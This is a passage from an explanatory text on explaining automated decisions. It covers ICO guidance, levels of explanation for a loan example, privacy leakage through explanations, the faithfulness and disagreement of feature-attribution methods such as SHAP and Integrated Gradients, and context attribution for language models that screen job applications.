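| Domain | Fairness matters most where people worry about discrimination, and safety where a mistake could injure someone |
| Impact | People facing serious consequences usually want to know that the decision was fair and safe, and what happens next |
| Data | People can change their spending, so they can use the reasons for a refusal. They can't change their genes, and may care more about what a diagnosis means and how reliable it is |
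| Urgency | When time is short, consequences and reliability come first |
| Audience | Experts can follow more of the reasoning, but the needs of the most vulnerable readers should guide the wording |

Considering the data is useful because a more important decision does not necessarily need a longer list of features. A patient with a serious genetic diagnosis may get more from the test's error rate than from a ranking of her genes. But the factors can conflict, as when a decision is both grave and urgent. The ICO offers no rule for combining them and recommends judging case by case.

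The ICO's guidance is still available, but it may not last in this form. It describes good practice and has never been a statutory code, as the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* makes clear. The ICO put it under review after Parliament changed the law in June 2025. On 31 March 2026 the ICO published separate draft guidance on automated decisions, described in Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). In the draft, the ICO tells organisations to avoid overly technical explanations, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. New regulations also require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon expected that code later in 2026, according to its *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

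### Four levels of explanation

Singh, Cheong and colleagues (2021), in *LEx*, a short position paper, arrange explanations in levels. Each level includes what the previous ones say. For our loan applicant, they might look like this:

| Level | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Decision only | We have refused your loan. |
| Features | We considered your income and your debt, with these weights. |
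| Contrast | We would have approved the loan if your income had been high. |
| Directive advice | You could take a second job or ask for a promotion. |

The right level depends on the stakes and on *sensitivity*, by which Singh and colleagues mean how strongly the person may react to an explanation or to a feature that it mentions. They illustrate the combinations with a grid:

| Stakes | Lower sensitivity | Higher sensitivity |
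|---|---|---|
| Low | A spam filter stops someone from opening a social media account | A shop recommends products based on a customer's purchases and demographic group |
| Medium | Software grades the writing in a student's exam | A recruitment system's decision on an applicant depends on a protected feature |
| High | A lender refuses a small trader a loan under a business rule | A court denies an accused person bail, for example because of a statistical link to a protected feature |

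People may want more explanation as the stakes rise, but they don't always want an explanation that tells them what to do. Singh and others found that people considered it "condescending" and "impolite" to tell a refused loan applicant to find a better-paid job. They found it more acceptable to say that the bank would have granted the loan if her income had been higher. On other matters, such as how many credit cards to have, people preferred direct advice.

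So for income, Singh and colleagues would give only the contrast unless the applicant asks for advice. But if an office worker is locked out of their account after too many failed logins, the help desk can go straight to instructions, because being told to wait 48 hours is unlikely to hurt anyone.

The grid is harder to apply than it looks, because sensitivity depends more on the feature and the reader than on the type of decision. The grid puts the small trader's loan in the less sensitive column, yet the worked example of a loan treats income as sensitive. Singh and colleagues also point out that mentioning ethnicity may hurt someone from a minority more than someone from the majority. They suggest that designers imagine they don't know which of these people they will be, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.

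A more serious problem is the rule that if one level is inappropriate, every higher level is too. If an accused person's bail depended on a correlation with a protected feature, and mentioning that feature is too sensitive, then under this rule the accused is told only the decision and loses the fact that would best support an appeal. Singh and colleagues don't say which level they would choose for bail.

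Tactful omissions can also mislead. If our bank left out the applicant's income and advised her only about her debt, she could pay off the debt and still not get the loan. Sensitivity seems to justify choosing words carefully and holding back unrequested advice, but not leaving out a fact that determined the decision.

### Sensitive data as a reason to look harder

Legally protected data need more checking, even when the model doesn't include them. The ICO describes a recruitment system trained on records in which people from certain all-male schools often got well-paid executive jobs. The system could learn to favour those schools and so discriminate against women without using anyone's sex as an input.

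Beaudouin and colleagues note that a counterfactual about something a person can't change may still be useful. "What would have happened if I were male?" doesn't help a woman improve her application, but the answer could reveal discrimination. But in the ICO's example it would reveal nothing, because the system uses her school as an input, not her sex.

To find the proxy, an auditor has to compare how often the system invites men and women to interview, which requires knowing the applicants' sex. Deleting this information to protect privacy makes the check much harder. The company can instead hide the information from the model and recruiters, let an auditor use it, and tell applicants only the result.

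### What an explanation can give away

Explanations can also reveal more than the organisation intends. Here are the Shapley values for the bank's four kinds of applicant, compared with the average applicant:

| Income | Debt | Income's value | Debt's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | −17.5 | −7.5 |
| low | low | −22.5 | +7.5 |
| high | high | +17.5 | −12.5 |
| high | low | +22.5 | +12.5 |

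Suppose the bank leaves the number for debt out of its letters because customers find the subject embarrassing. Anyone who knows the formula can still work out the applicant's debt from the number for income alone, because the two features interact and every number in the income column is different.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Some of these studies apply similar reasoning to real models. In one, researchers used services from Google, Microsoft and IBM to estimate customers' private data from their Shapley values. In another, explanations helped to reveal a sensitive feature the researchers had removed, because other features were correlated with it. An attribution report about a person is therefore personal information too, and a bank should be careful about who sees it.

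Other attacks target people who never asked for an explanation. An attacker may try to find out whether a particular person was among the past customers or patients whose records were used to train a model. If the model was trained on hospital records, the attacker learns that the person was in hospital. Explanations can help the attacker because models often behave differently on cases they were trained on. Training tends to push a model's boundary between outcomes away from those cases, so small changes to them affect its output less.

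Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, ran 100 such attacks on each of six datasets. Half of the people tested were in the training data, so guessing whether someone was in it would be right 50 percent of the time. Attacks using gradient explanations did better than guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital records, which have hundreds or thousands of features per person, but not on census records or records of diabetic patients, which have far fewer. The Texas model had largely memorised its training data: it was 98 percent accurate on those cases and 52 percent accurate on new ones. The census model was 85 percent accurate on both.

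Credit data seem to fall in between. Oksuz and colleagues report a study by Pawelczyk and colleagues that used the distance between a person's file and their counterfactual to guess who was in the training data. On home equity loan records, the best attack correctly identified 5.13 percent of the people in the training data and wrongly named 1 percent of the others. The threat depends on what the attacker already knows. If half of the people checked were in the data, about 84 percent of those named would be correct matches, but if only one in 100 were, about 5 percent would be. In several tests on census and diabetes data, the attack did little better than chance.

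The model's predictions can leak this information even without explanations, so the risk of an explanation depends on how much more it reveals. In an experiment with recordings of brain activity, counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. Shokri and colleagues found no gain from explanations when the attacker already knew the size of the model's error on each case.

They also studied explanations that show people the training cases that most influenced a decision. These explanations reveal real records directly, and members of minorities are most at risk because unusual cases influence a model more. A careless explanation may therefore do the most harm to the groups with the strongest reason to want decisions checked for discrimination.

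Defences can partly reduce this leakage. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image data and found up to 74.9 percent more leakage than earlier work reported. Adding noise to the explanations, capping extreme values or hiding some of them reduced the leakage by between 46.5 and 95 percent, and made the explanations at most 3.3 percent less useful on average. These figures may not hold for loan files. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better explanations tend to leak more, which suggests a conflict between privacy and usefulness. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that no defence always works.

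In one study of census data, 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original model about 93 percent of the time. The bank therefore has a reason to treat a single letter differently from an online tool that answers unlimited "what if" questions.

### Four decisions and three readers

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort readers by their goals and knowledge, since job titles can be misleading. Developers know the technology but often little about lending or medicine. Operators, such as bankers and doctors, know their field but often little about the technology. Auditors know a moderate amount about both, and the people affected may know little about either. Dhar and colleagues consider counterfactuals suitable for everyone except developers, and feature attributions suitable mainly for developers and auditors.

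The table applies these distinctions to a film recommendation and three decisions from the grid. The entries are judgements about what each reader could use, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Decision | Person affected | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | One line, such as which earlier film prompted it, and a way to turn that off | The signals that drive recommendations in general | Whether some groups of viewers consistently see different offers |
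| Exam grade | Where the answer lost marks, what a better one would have included, and how to ask for a human marker | Signs that the software may have misread an unusual answer | How often the software disagrees with human markers, and for which students |
| Loan | The main reasons, a change that would have reversed the refusal, and the facts on file, with advice on request | The attributions with their baseline, and a warning if the case is unlike past ones | Approval rates by group, tests for proxies and a sample of decision logs |
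| Bail | Every fact used, whether a protected feature or a proxy played a part, and enough time to challenge it | What the score predicts, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong | Error rates by group, full logs and access to the model |

The person affected needs much more explanation for a bail decision than for a film recommendation. The difference is smaller for the auditor, because even a film service can treat groups of people differently. An interpretable model would make several of these entries easier to supply, especially for bail, but the judge would still need error rates.

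### Who sets the level

The organisation that makes the decisions usually also chooses how to explain them. The ICO asks it to document its choice, and Singh and colleagues ask its designers to imagine themselves in other people's position, but it still has an interest in saying little. Most of the seven costs fall on the bank, while many of the benefits go to applicants, so a bank that weighs them itself is likely to overestimate the costs and underestimate the benefits.

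Beaudouin and colleagues want organisations to set the level of explanation when they assess the system's impact, with review by an independent body. The review would help most if the reviewer could order a fuller explanation as well as comment on the reasoning. The law also limits the organisation's choice by setting minimum requirements for significant decisions and special category data.

Another answer is to give applicants some control over how much explanation they get. The bank could send every refused applicant the main reasons and a counterfactual, and offer further detail or advice on request. Applicants who ask for advice are also less likely to find it condescending. But people who know how to complain would get better explanations than people who don't, so the first letter has to contain enough information for an applicant to notice a mistake.

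### When small decisions add up

A cost-benefit test applied to one decision at a time can miss harm that builds up over many decisions. The ICO recognises part of this problem when it warns that "low" impact systems can still be unfair, for instance if they show adverts for leadership jobs mainly to men.

Suppose a website shows each of 50 such adverts to 10 percent of men and 5 percent of women, chosen at random each time. Missing one advert does hardly any harm. Over all 50, however, the chance of never seeing one is

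$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\% \text{ for a man} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\% \text{ for a woman}$$

A woman is about 15 times as likely as a man to see none of the adverts. She can't ask for an explanation because she doesn't know about the adverts she missed. Even if the website explained each decision to her, no single explanation would show that women are more likely than men to see none.

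The flexible view can accommodate this if organisations assess the stakes of all a system's decisions together, as well as the stakes of each one. The right response would be to audit the whole system, since attaching a long explanation to every advert would cost a lot and reveal little. Low stakes can justify giving the individual a short message, but not leaving the system unexamined.

### An explanation needs a question

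The 2026 paper *Explanation for Whom?* raises a different objection. A developer and a regulator can study the same chart of attributions and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. Researchers usually judge explanations by whether they match the model and are short and stable, but an explanation can meet all three criteria without answering the reader's question.

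Philosophers met the same problem with an older theory that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. We can derive the applicant's score of 20 from the bank's formula. That answers someone who asks how the bank calculated the score, but not someone who asks whether the bank discriminates.

This is a problem for any table with one column per audience. The same applicant may want to know today whether her file contains a mistake and next month how to get a loan. If a bank also writes separate explanations for applicants and regulators, the two may contradict each other without anyone noticing. *Explanation for Whom?* proposes a single record of the decision that answers several legitimate questions, labels each answer with its question, and leaves any differences between the answers visible. For our applicant, it might read:

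| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the bank reach a score of 20? | Everyone starts at 20, and none of the formula's three additions applied to her |
| Why did she score lower than the best customers? | Income accounts for 40 points and debt for 20 |
| Why did she score lower than someone only just approved? | Income accounts for all 30 points |
| Which single change would have reversed the refusal? | A high income, but not low debt |
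| Would she be more likely to repay if she had less debt? | The formula can't show this |

Someone still has to decide which questions are legitimate, and a fuller record takes longer to read and exposes more information if it leaks. The fuller record's advantage is clearest for debt, which accounts for 20 points in the second row and none in the third. The fourth row shows that low debt alone wouldn't be enough.

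## Do attributions report what the model does?

A bank that gives refused applicants a list of reasons needs the list to be accurate about its model. Supporters of feature attribution think attributions can provide an accurate list if the bank names its method and baseline. Supporters of simpler models think attributions are too unreliable to defend when a decision matters. We can't settle this disagreement with the loan formula, because anyone can check its attributions against a table of four rows. A large neural network has no such table, and nobody knows the right attributions beforehand.

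The dispute is about *faithfulness*, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that most definitions of faithfulness are informal, and proposes two checkable conditions. First, the attributions must predict, within a stated tolerance, how a particular kind of change to the input affects the output. Second, the model's training must have covered that kind of change, since otherwise its response may be little better than a guess.

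### Tests without an answer key

The most common test is to delete features and see whether the output changes as the attributions predict. In the loan case, we can "delete" a fact about the applicant by replacing it with that of the person who scores 80. Here is how much her score rises, next to the rise that each method's numbers predict:

| Replaced fact | Actual rise | Gradient times distance | LIME | Shapley values |
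|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Debt | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Both | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Average squared error | | 133 | 50 | 67 |

Gradients make no errors when we replace one fact at a time, and Shapley values make none when we replace both. LIME has the smallest error over all three rows. No method could get every row right, because the two single changes add up to 40 but the joint change is 60.

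Other tests use the attributions only to pick the few highest-ranked features. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output moves when we remove those features, and *sufficiency* measures how far it moves when we keep only those. A good list should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. All three methods in the table rank income first, so these tests can't separate them if the list has one entry. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses both measures, along with one based on errors like those in the table, and notes that the measures disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such measures on tabular data and notes that the number of options leaves users unsure how to proceed.

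Deletion tests also need a baseline, a value to replace each deleted feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of baseline strongly affects which attribution method ranks highest, so using these tests to compare methods introduces another baseline problem.

To avoid feeding a model distorted inputs, a tester can delete the top features from all the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often need explanations for models they have no access to and so can't retrain. The result can also be misleading. In the town where income and debt always go together, a bank could delete income, retrain, and get a model that uses debt to score everyone as before. Income would then seem hardly to have mattered, even if the original model used nothing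 else.

Researchers can also test an attribution method by training a model to rely on a feature they chose. For example, they might add a small stamp to every training picture of one class, confirm that moving the stamp changes the network's output, and check whether the attributions highlight it. But a method that finds a stamp may still miss a subtler pattern, and researchers don't know in advance what drives a real loan model's decisions.

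### Heat maps of a network that knows nothing

A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced those weights with random ones and checked whether the heat maps changed. A map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned.

Their largest network, Inception v3, recognises objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the map after each step with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

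In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained the small networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to medical scans at random. If an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on random diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scans relate to the real ones.

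| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes substantially |
| GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last layer that still has a spatial layout | The map changes | The map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | The signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains | The signs change, but the digit remains visible |
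| Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient | The map stays the same | The map changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

The outlines remain with Integrated Gradients because the method multiplies an average slope by each pixel's distance from the baseline. For a digit on a black background, with a black baseline, that distance is 0 everywhere except in the digit, so the digit shows up in the map whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation. They also found that an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any model, produces images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

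This result weakens evidence such as the eye scans in which Integrated Gradients highlighted what looked like lesions. It matters less for loan files, which have no outlines to recognise. In a loan file, a change in an attribution's sign turns a reason for refusal into a reason for approval, and Integrated Gradients attributions did change sign under randomisation.

Later studies complicate the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can obscure the effect of the weights, and describes purpose-built tasks on which Guided Backpropagation does as well as ordinary gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that the attributions from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified change when the weights are randomized, though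 the results depended on how the researchers chose the random weights.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a method's numbers are right. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. The test can still rule a method out for jobs such as finding faults in a model.

### Six methods, one prediction

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, so a bank may not be able to gain confidence in a list of reasons by comparing several methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

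Almost all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because different methods use different scales. They cared whether the lists had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets.

On COMPAS records with seven features, the researchers compared all 15 pairs of methods on a neural network's predictions. In 14 of the pairs, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The disagreement was sometimes stronger on German credit records, which have more features. It was strongest for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists.

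On images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both divide a picture into patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, both work with single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and both measure slopes. Gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, and both multiply slopes by how far a feature is from some reference value. Suppose a score rises with income. Someone with a below-average income then has a positive slope for income but a negative contribution compared with the average. Both results are correct, but they would seem contradictory to someone who thought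 they measured the same thing.

Few people seem to know how to handle such conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 percent of their answers. This figure doesn't indicate how common disagreement is, because the pairs were chosen to show varying amounts of agreement. When participants had to choose, they picked Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time it was an option. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent relied on ad hoc rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

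A bank whose staff can choose freely among six lists can also choose the most convenient one.

### Small changes and new models

People also expect an explanation to be stable. It seems odd for the bank to give two nearly identical applicants different reasons. *Robustness* tests therefore change an input slightly and measure how much the attributions change.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that a poor result on such tests can come from a weakness in the model rather than in the attribution method. If a network treats two similar pictures differently, faithful explanations should differ too. In one example, they changed each pixel of a picture by a random amount up to 0.05. The altered pictures still looked similar to the original, but the network misclassified about half of them. With changes up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent.

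They propose comparing attributions only between inputs that are close together and get nearly the same output for the predicted class. For each picture, they train a generator to produce suitable variants, then measure the average distance between the attributions. This is fairer to the attribution method, but similar outputs can still have different reasons. For example, the bank lends the smaller of two amounts, one supported by income and the other by collateral. An applicant with amounts of 1.00 and 1.01 gets the same loan as one with 1.01 and 1.00, but income limits the first loan and collateral limits the second. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to whichever is the limit, so its attribution switches from income to collateral when the reason for the loan's size does.

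Mathematical results also limit how stable we can expect SHAP to be. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that SHAP may meet three of its reliability requirements only under restrictive assumptions, including a smooth model. Models made of decision trees, common in credit scoring, aren't smooth because their outputs jump at each cut-off.

Retraining causes a different kind of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking based on a single trained model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It reports that the "most important feature" changes in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In its credit example, the developer trains a model 20 times from different random starting points, and SHAP can rank income as the main driver about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. SHAP computes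 the right Shapley values for each model, but the models differ even though they learned from the same data. The main reason in a truthful refusal letter can therefore depend on which model the bank happened to train.

People can also manipulate attributions deliberately while hardly changing the predictions, as Sarpong and Commey note.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

The objections so far concern how people compute or test attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* raises a problem that remains even when attributions are computed perfectly.

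Suppose a score depends on one feature, *x*, which measures how much credit someone already uses. Moderate use shows experience and heavy use suggests trouble:

$$f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Suppose a model scores applicants by 4*x* − 3*x*². The baseline is a person with *x* = 0, who scores 0, and an applicant with *x* = 1 scores 4 − 3 = 1. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between these scores, so the only feature must get an attribution of 1 − 0 = +1. But the score's slope is 4 − 6*x*, which is −2 at *x* = 1. If the applicant raises *x* to 1.1, her score falls to 0.77.

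Other models give her the same attribution and respond differently to the same change:

| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Score at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | +1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2x − x² | +1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 4x − 3x² | +1 | −2 | 0.77 |

The attribution of +1 is correct for all three, but she can't tell from it whether to use more credit, use less or leave it alone. An attribution of 0 can be just as misleading. Under 4*x* − 3*x*², someone with *x* = 4/3 scores 0, the same as the baseline, so the attribution is 0. Yet the slope there is −4, steeper than any in the table.

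The theorem shows that this is a general problem for methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Linear here means only that when a model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. A single training record far enough away satisfies the baseline condition. Finally, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

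Now pick any behaviour near the case, such as "rises steeply" or "stays flat", and any number at all. The theorem's proof shows that some model in the class behaves that way and receives that number as its attribution. With a single-point baseline, the construction is short:

1. Choose a model that depends on only one feature, so that linearity reduces the problem to a single curve.
2. Give the curve the desired shape near the case.
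3. Completeness fixes the attribution as the curve's height at the case minus its height at the baseline. Set the height at the baseline to produce the desired number.
4. Join the two parts with straight lines.

Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell which behaviour the model has. The paper expresses this as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls with it". *Specificity* is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both taken for the least favourable model. For every possible rule for reading the attributions,

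$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem limits what users can learn from attribution methods that meet its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey summarise it slightly inaccurately, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep.

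### How often does it go wrong?

A single bad model is enough to break a worst-case guarantee, and such models might be rare in practice, so the paper also looks at averages.

Suppose a model computes *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline is symmetric around 0 with an average *x*² of 0.6. At *x* = 1, the attribution is 0.4*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* is above 2.5. The slope there is 2*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* is above 0.5. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

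The paper gives a range of 25 to 50 percent for how often the signs conflict on curves of this kind. That range seems to depend on a baseline balanced around 0, which the paper's stated conditions don't require. If the baseline were fixed at 0.8, close to the case, the signs would conflict only about 2 percent of the time.

The experiments used neural networks trained on eight real datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit applications, and three were sets of images. For each dataset, the researchers trained 10 networks and explained 20 cases with each. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. This showed them whether raising the feature actually helps more than lowering it, and whether the output is actually sensitive to the feature at all.

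SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also failed in many cases. On image data, every method performed close to random guessing.

These results are less damaging than they sound, because the researchers took a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help. That reading fails for our applicant, whose income has an attribution of −40 because it is *low*, even though raising it would increase her score. Even in a linear model, the sign depends on both whether the person is above or below the baseline and whether raising the feature increases or decreases the score. A careful user would divide the attribution by the distance from the baseline. Here, dividing −40 by −1 gives +40, which correctly indicates that a higher income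 would increase her score.

Consistent with this explanation, Integrated Gradients generally did better when every feature's baseline was its lowest value, so that nobody could be below it. Even then it was often close to guessing. The researchers defend their reading by citing published work that uses attributions the same way. They also describe a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on survival.

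The image experiments have a different limitation because they tested single pixels, and few people who look at a heat map want to know about just one.

The theorem holds however the sign is read, because it covers every possible rule. In the quadratic example, dividing +1 by a distance of 1 still gives the wrong direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a related weakness for features inside a language model, where SHAP values tracked the size of a feature's effect moderately well but not its direction.

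### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere, so a comparison with a distant baseline also describes what happens nearby. It doesn't apply to gradients either, because they aren't complete. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes but can mislead about larger ones. In the quadratic example, the slope of −2 correctly indicates that using a little less credit will raise the score, but an applicant who goes from *x* = 1 to below 1/3 ends up with a lower score than she started with.

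The theorem supports simpler models less than it may seem to, because the quadratic is already a readable additive model with one curve. Its contribution of +1 is exact, but it is no more useful as advice than a Shapley value computed for a black box. The advantage of the readable model is that the bank can show the applicant the whole curve, so she can see that her score would peak at *x* = 2/3.

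The theorem also doesn't show that attributions are false. The applicant who scores 1 does score 1 point more than the baseline, and the feature accounts for all of that difference. The mistake is to use this fact to predict what would happen if she changed.

### Running the model again

For questions about changes, the paper recommends making the changes and running the model. Suppose we want to know whether a feature affects the output noticeably when it moves by up to δ. We try *n* random values in that range and see whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output never changes faster than *L* units per unit of the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

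$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, a movement of 5 percent and an effect of 1 percent, the term in brackets is 0.6. Five runs are then enough for a probability of 92 percent. Several features together require far more runs, because their combined effect might appear only at particular combinations of values. The paper's example, with 10 features, needs roughly 20,000 runs for a probability over 90 percent.

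That is still practical for a bank that scores an application in a fraction of a second, and most questions about a loan involve one or two features. But applicants usually can't run the bank's model themselves, so they would depend on the bank to do it. The answer would also describe only how the model behaves, which may differ from how things work in the world.

### Matching the test to the use

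An attribution can be reliable for one question and useless for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether SHAP is faithful in general.

| Question | What the attribution can show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| How does the gap from a named baseline divide? | The division, under the method's rule | Add up the numbers, and estimate the error if the method uses samples |
| Does the model use this feature? | With exact marginal Shapley values, any number except 0 means yes, but a 0 can hide effects that cancel out | Vary the feature in many files |
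| Would a higher value raise the score? | Nothing dependable, unless the model is linear | Raise it slightly and run the model |
| Would a particular change reverse the refusal? | Nothing dependable | Make the change and run the model |
| Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | Where to look first | Alter the suspect feature and see whether the outputs change |

The last row fits the most successful uses of attribution, such as the discovery that a text classifier depended on words from message headers. An attribution can be a good lead without being exactly right, as long as someone follows it up.

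A refusal letter has to meet a higher standard, and the bank could test its letters. Suppose each letter names the feature with the most negative attribution as the main reason. The bank could take 1,000 past refusals, change the named feature in each file to a value typical of approved applicants, and run the model again. It would count how many refusals become approvals, then repeat the test with a feature picked at random. It should decide beforehand how large a difference between the two counts it requires, and leave out any altered file that describes a person who couldn't exist.

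Our invented bank would pass this test if it compared applicants with the person who scores 80, because income would then be the main reason for refusing both kinds of applicant. It would fail if it used the person who scores 30 as the baseline, because its letter to our applicant would then list debt as the only reason.

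## Can a language model's decision be traced to its input?

The bank's formula takes two facts and returns a number. An employer that screens job applications with a large language model gives it a CV, a job description and an instruction, and gets back text, such as "Reject: too little management experience". An insurer can use the same kind of model on a claim file. We can still ask which inputs produced the result, but the question is harder to answer than it was for the loan, in several ways.

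A language model's input features are words, and their effect depends on the words around them. "Managed" helps an applicant in "managed a team of 12" and hurts her in "managed only two months in the job". The model writes its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probabilities for each from the prompt and everything it has written so far. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same CV can lead to an interview in one run and a rejection in the next. Part of the basis for a decision comes from the model's training rather than the prompt, such as what it associates with a university that the CV names but doesn't describe.

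### Deleting passages

Most methods get around the randomness by holding one answer fixed and measuring how probable it is. In some of the experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ran each prompt 500 times, kept the most frequent answer, and then had the model compute the probability of that answer token by token. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score for the whole answer:

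$$\log p(Y \mid C) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid C, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *C* is the prompt, *Y* is the answer and $y_t$ is its *t*-th token. To score a passage, we delete it and measure how much the sum falls. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) calls the general task *context attribution*, which is feature attribution with passages as the features.

Deleting one passage at a time fails when a CV repeats itself. Suppose a haulage firm needs drivers with a lorry licence, and an applicant mentions hers twice:

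| What the model reads | Probability of "interview" |
|---|---|
| The full CV | 80% |
| Without the licence in the skills list | 78% |
| Without the licence in the job history | 77% |
| Without either | 20% |

Deleting both mentions of the licence lowers her score by 60 points, but deleting either one alone lowers it by only 2 or 3, which makes the licence seem unimportant. The Shapley values of the two mentions would be 29.5 and 30.5 points, but a CV with dozens of passages has too many combinations to calculate such values exactly.

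Methods that need fewer calls to the model run it on only a sample of combinations and fit a simple model to the results, much as LIME does. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) discusses these methods alongside gradients and faster ways of deleting single passages, and compares them by the number of calls. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each new combination based on earlier results, which reduced the number of calls by up to 30 percent with no loss of quality. Their method uses token probabilities but doesn't need access to the network's internals, so an employer could apply it to a rented model if the provider reveals those probabilities.

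A high score for a passage can reflect its effect on the wording of an answer more than on the decision. For example, a model might answer "Reject: her lorry licence expired in March". Without the passage about the licence, it would be unlikely to produce that sentence, but it might still reject her for another reason. An employer who wants to know what affected the decision should compare the probabilities of "interview" and "reject", or run the model several times without the passage and count how often it gives each decision.

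Some details can't sensibly be deleted. Every applicant has a name, so to test its effect we have to replace it with another name. The result then depends on which name we choose, which is the baseline problem again.

### The prompt or the training

Suppose an insurer's model rejects a claim and cites clause 14 of the policy. The model wrote the citation along with the rest of the answer, so it doesn't by itself show that the clause influenced the decision. The insurer can test for this influence by deleting clause 14 and running the model again. If the rejection is just as probable, another passage may have the same content, or the model may have learned the rule from similar policies during training.

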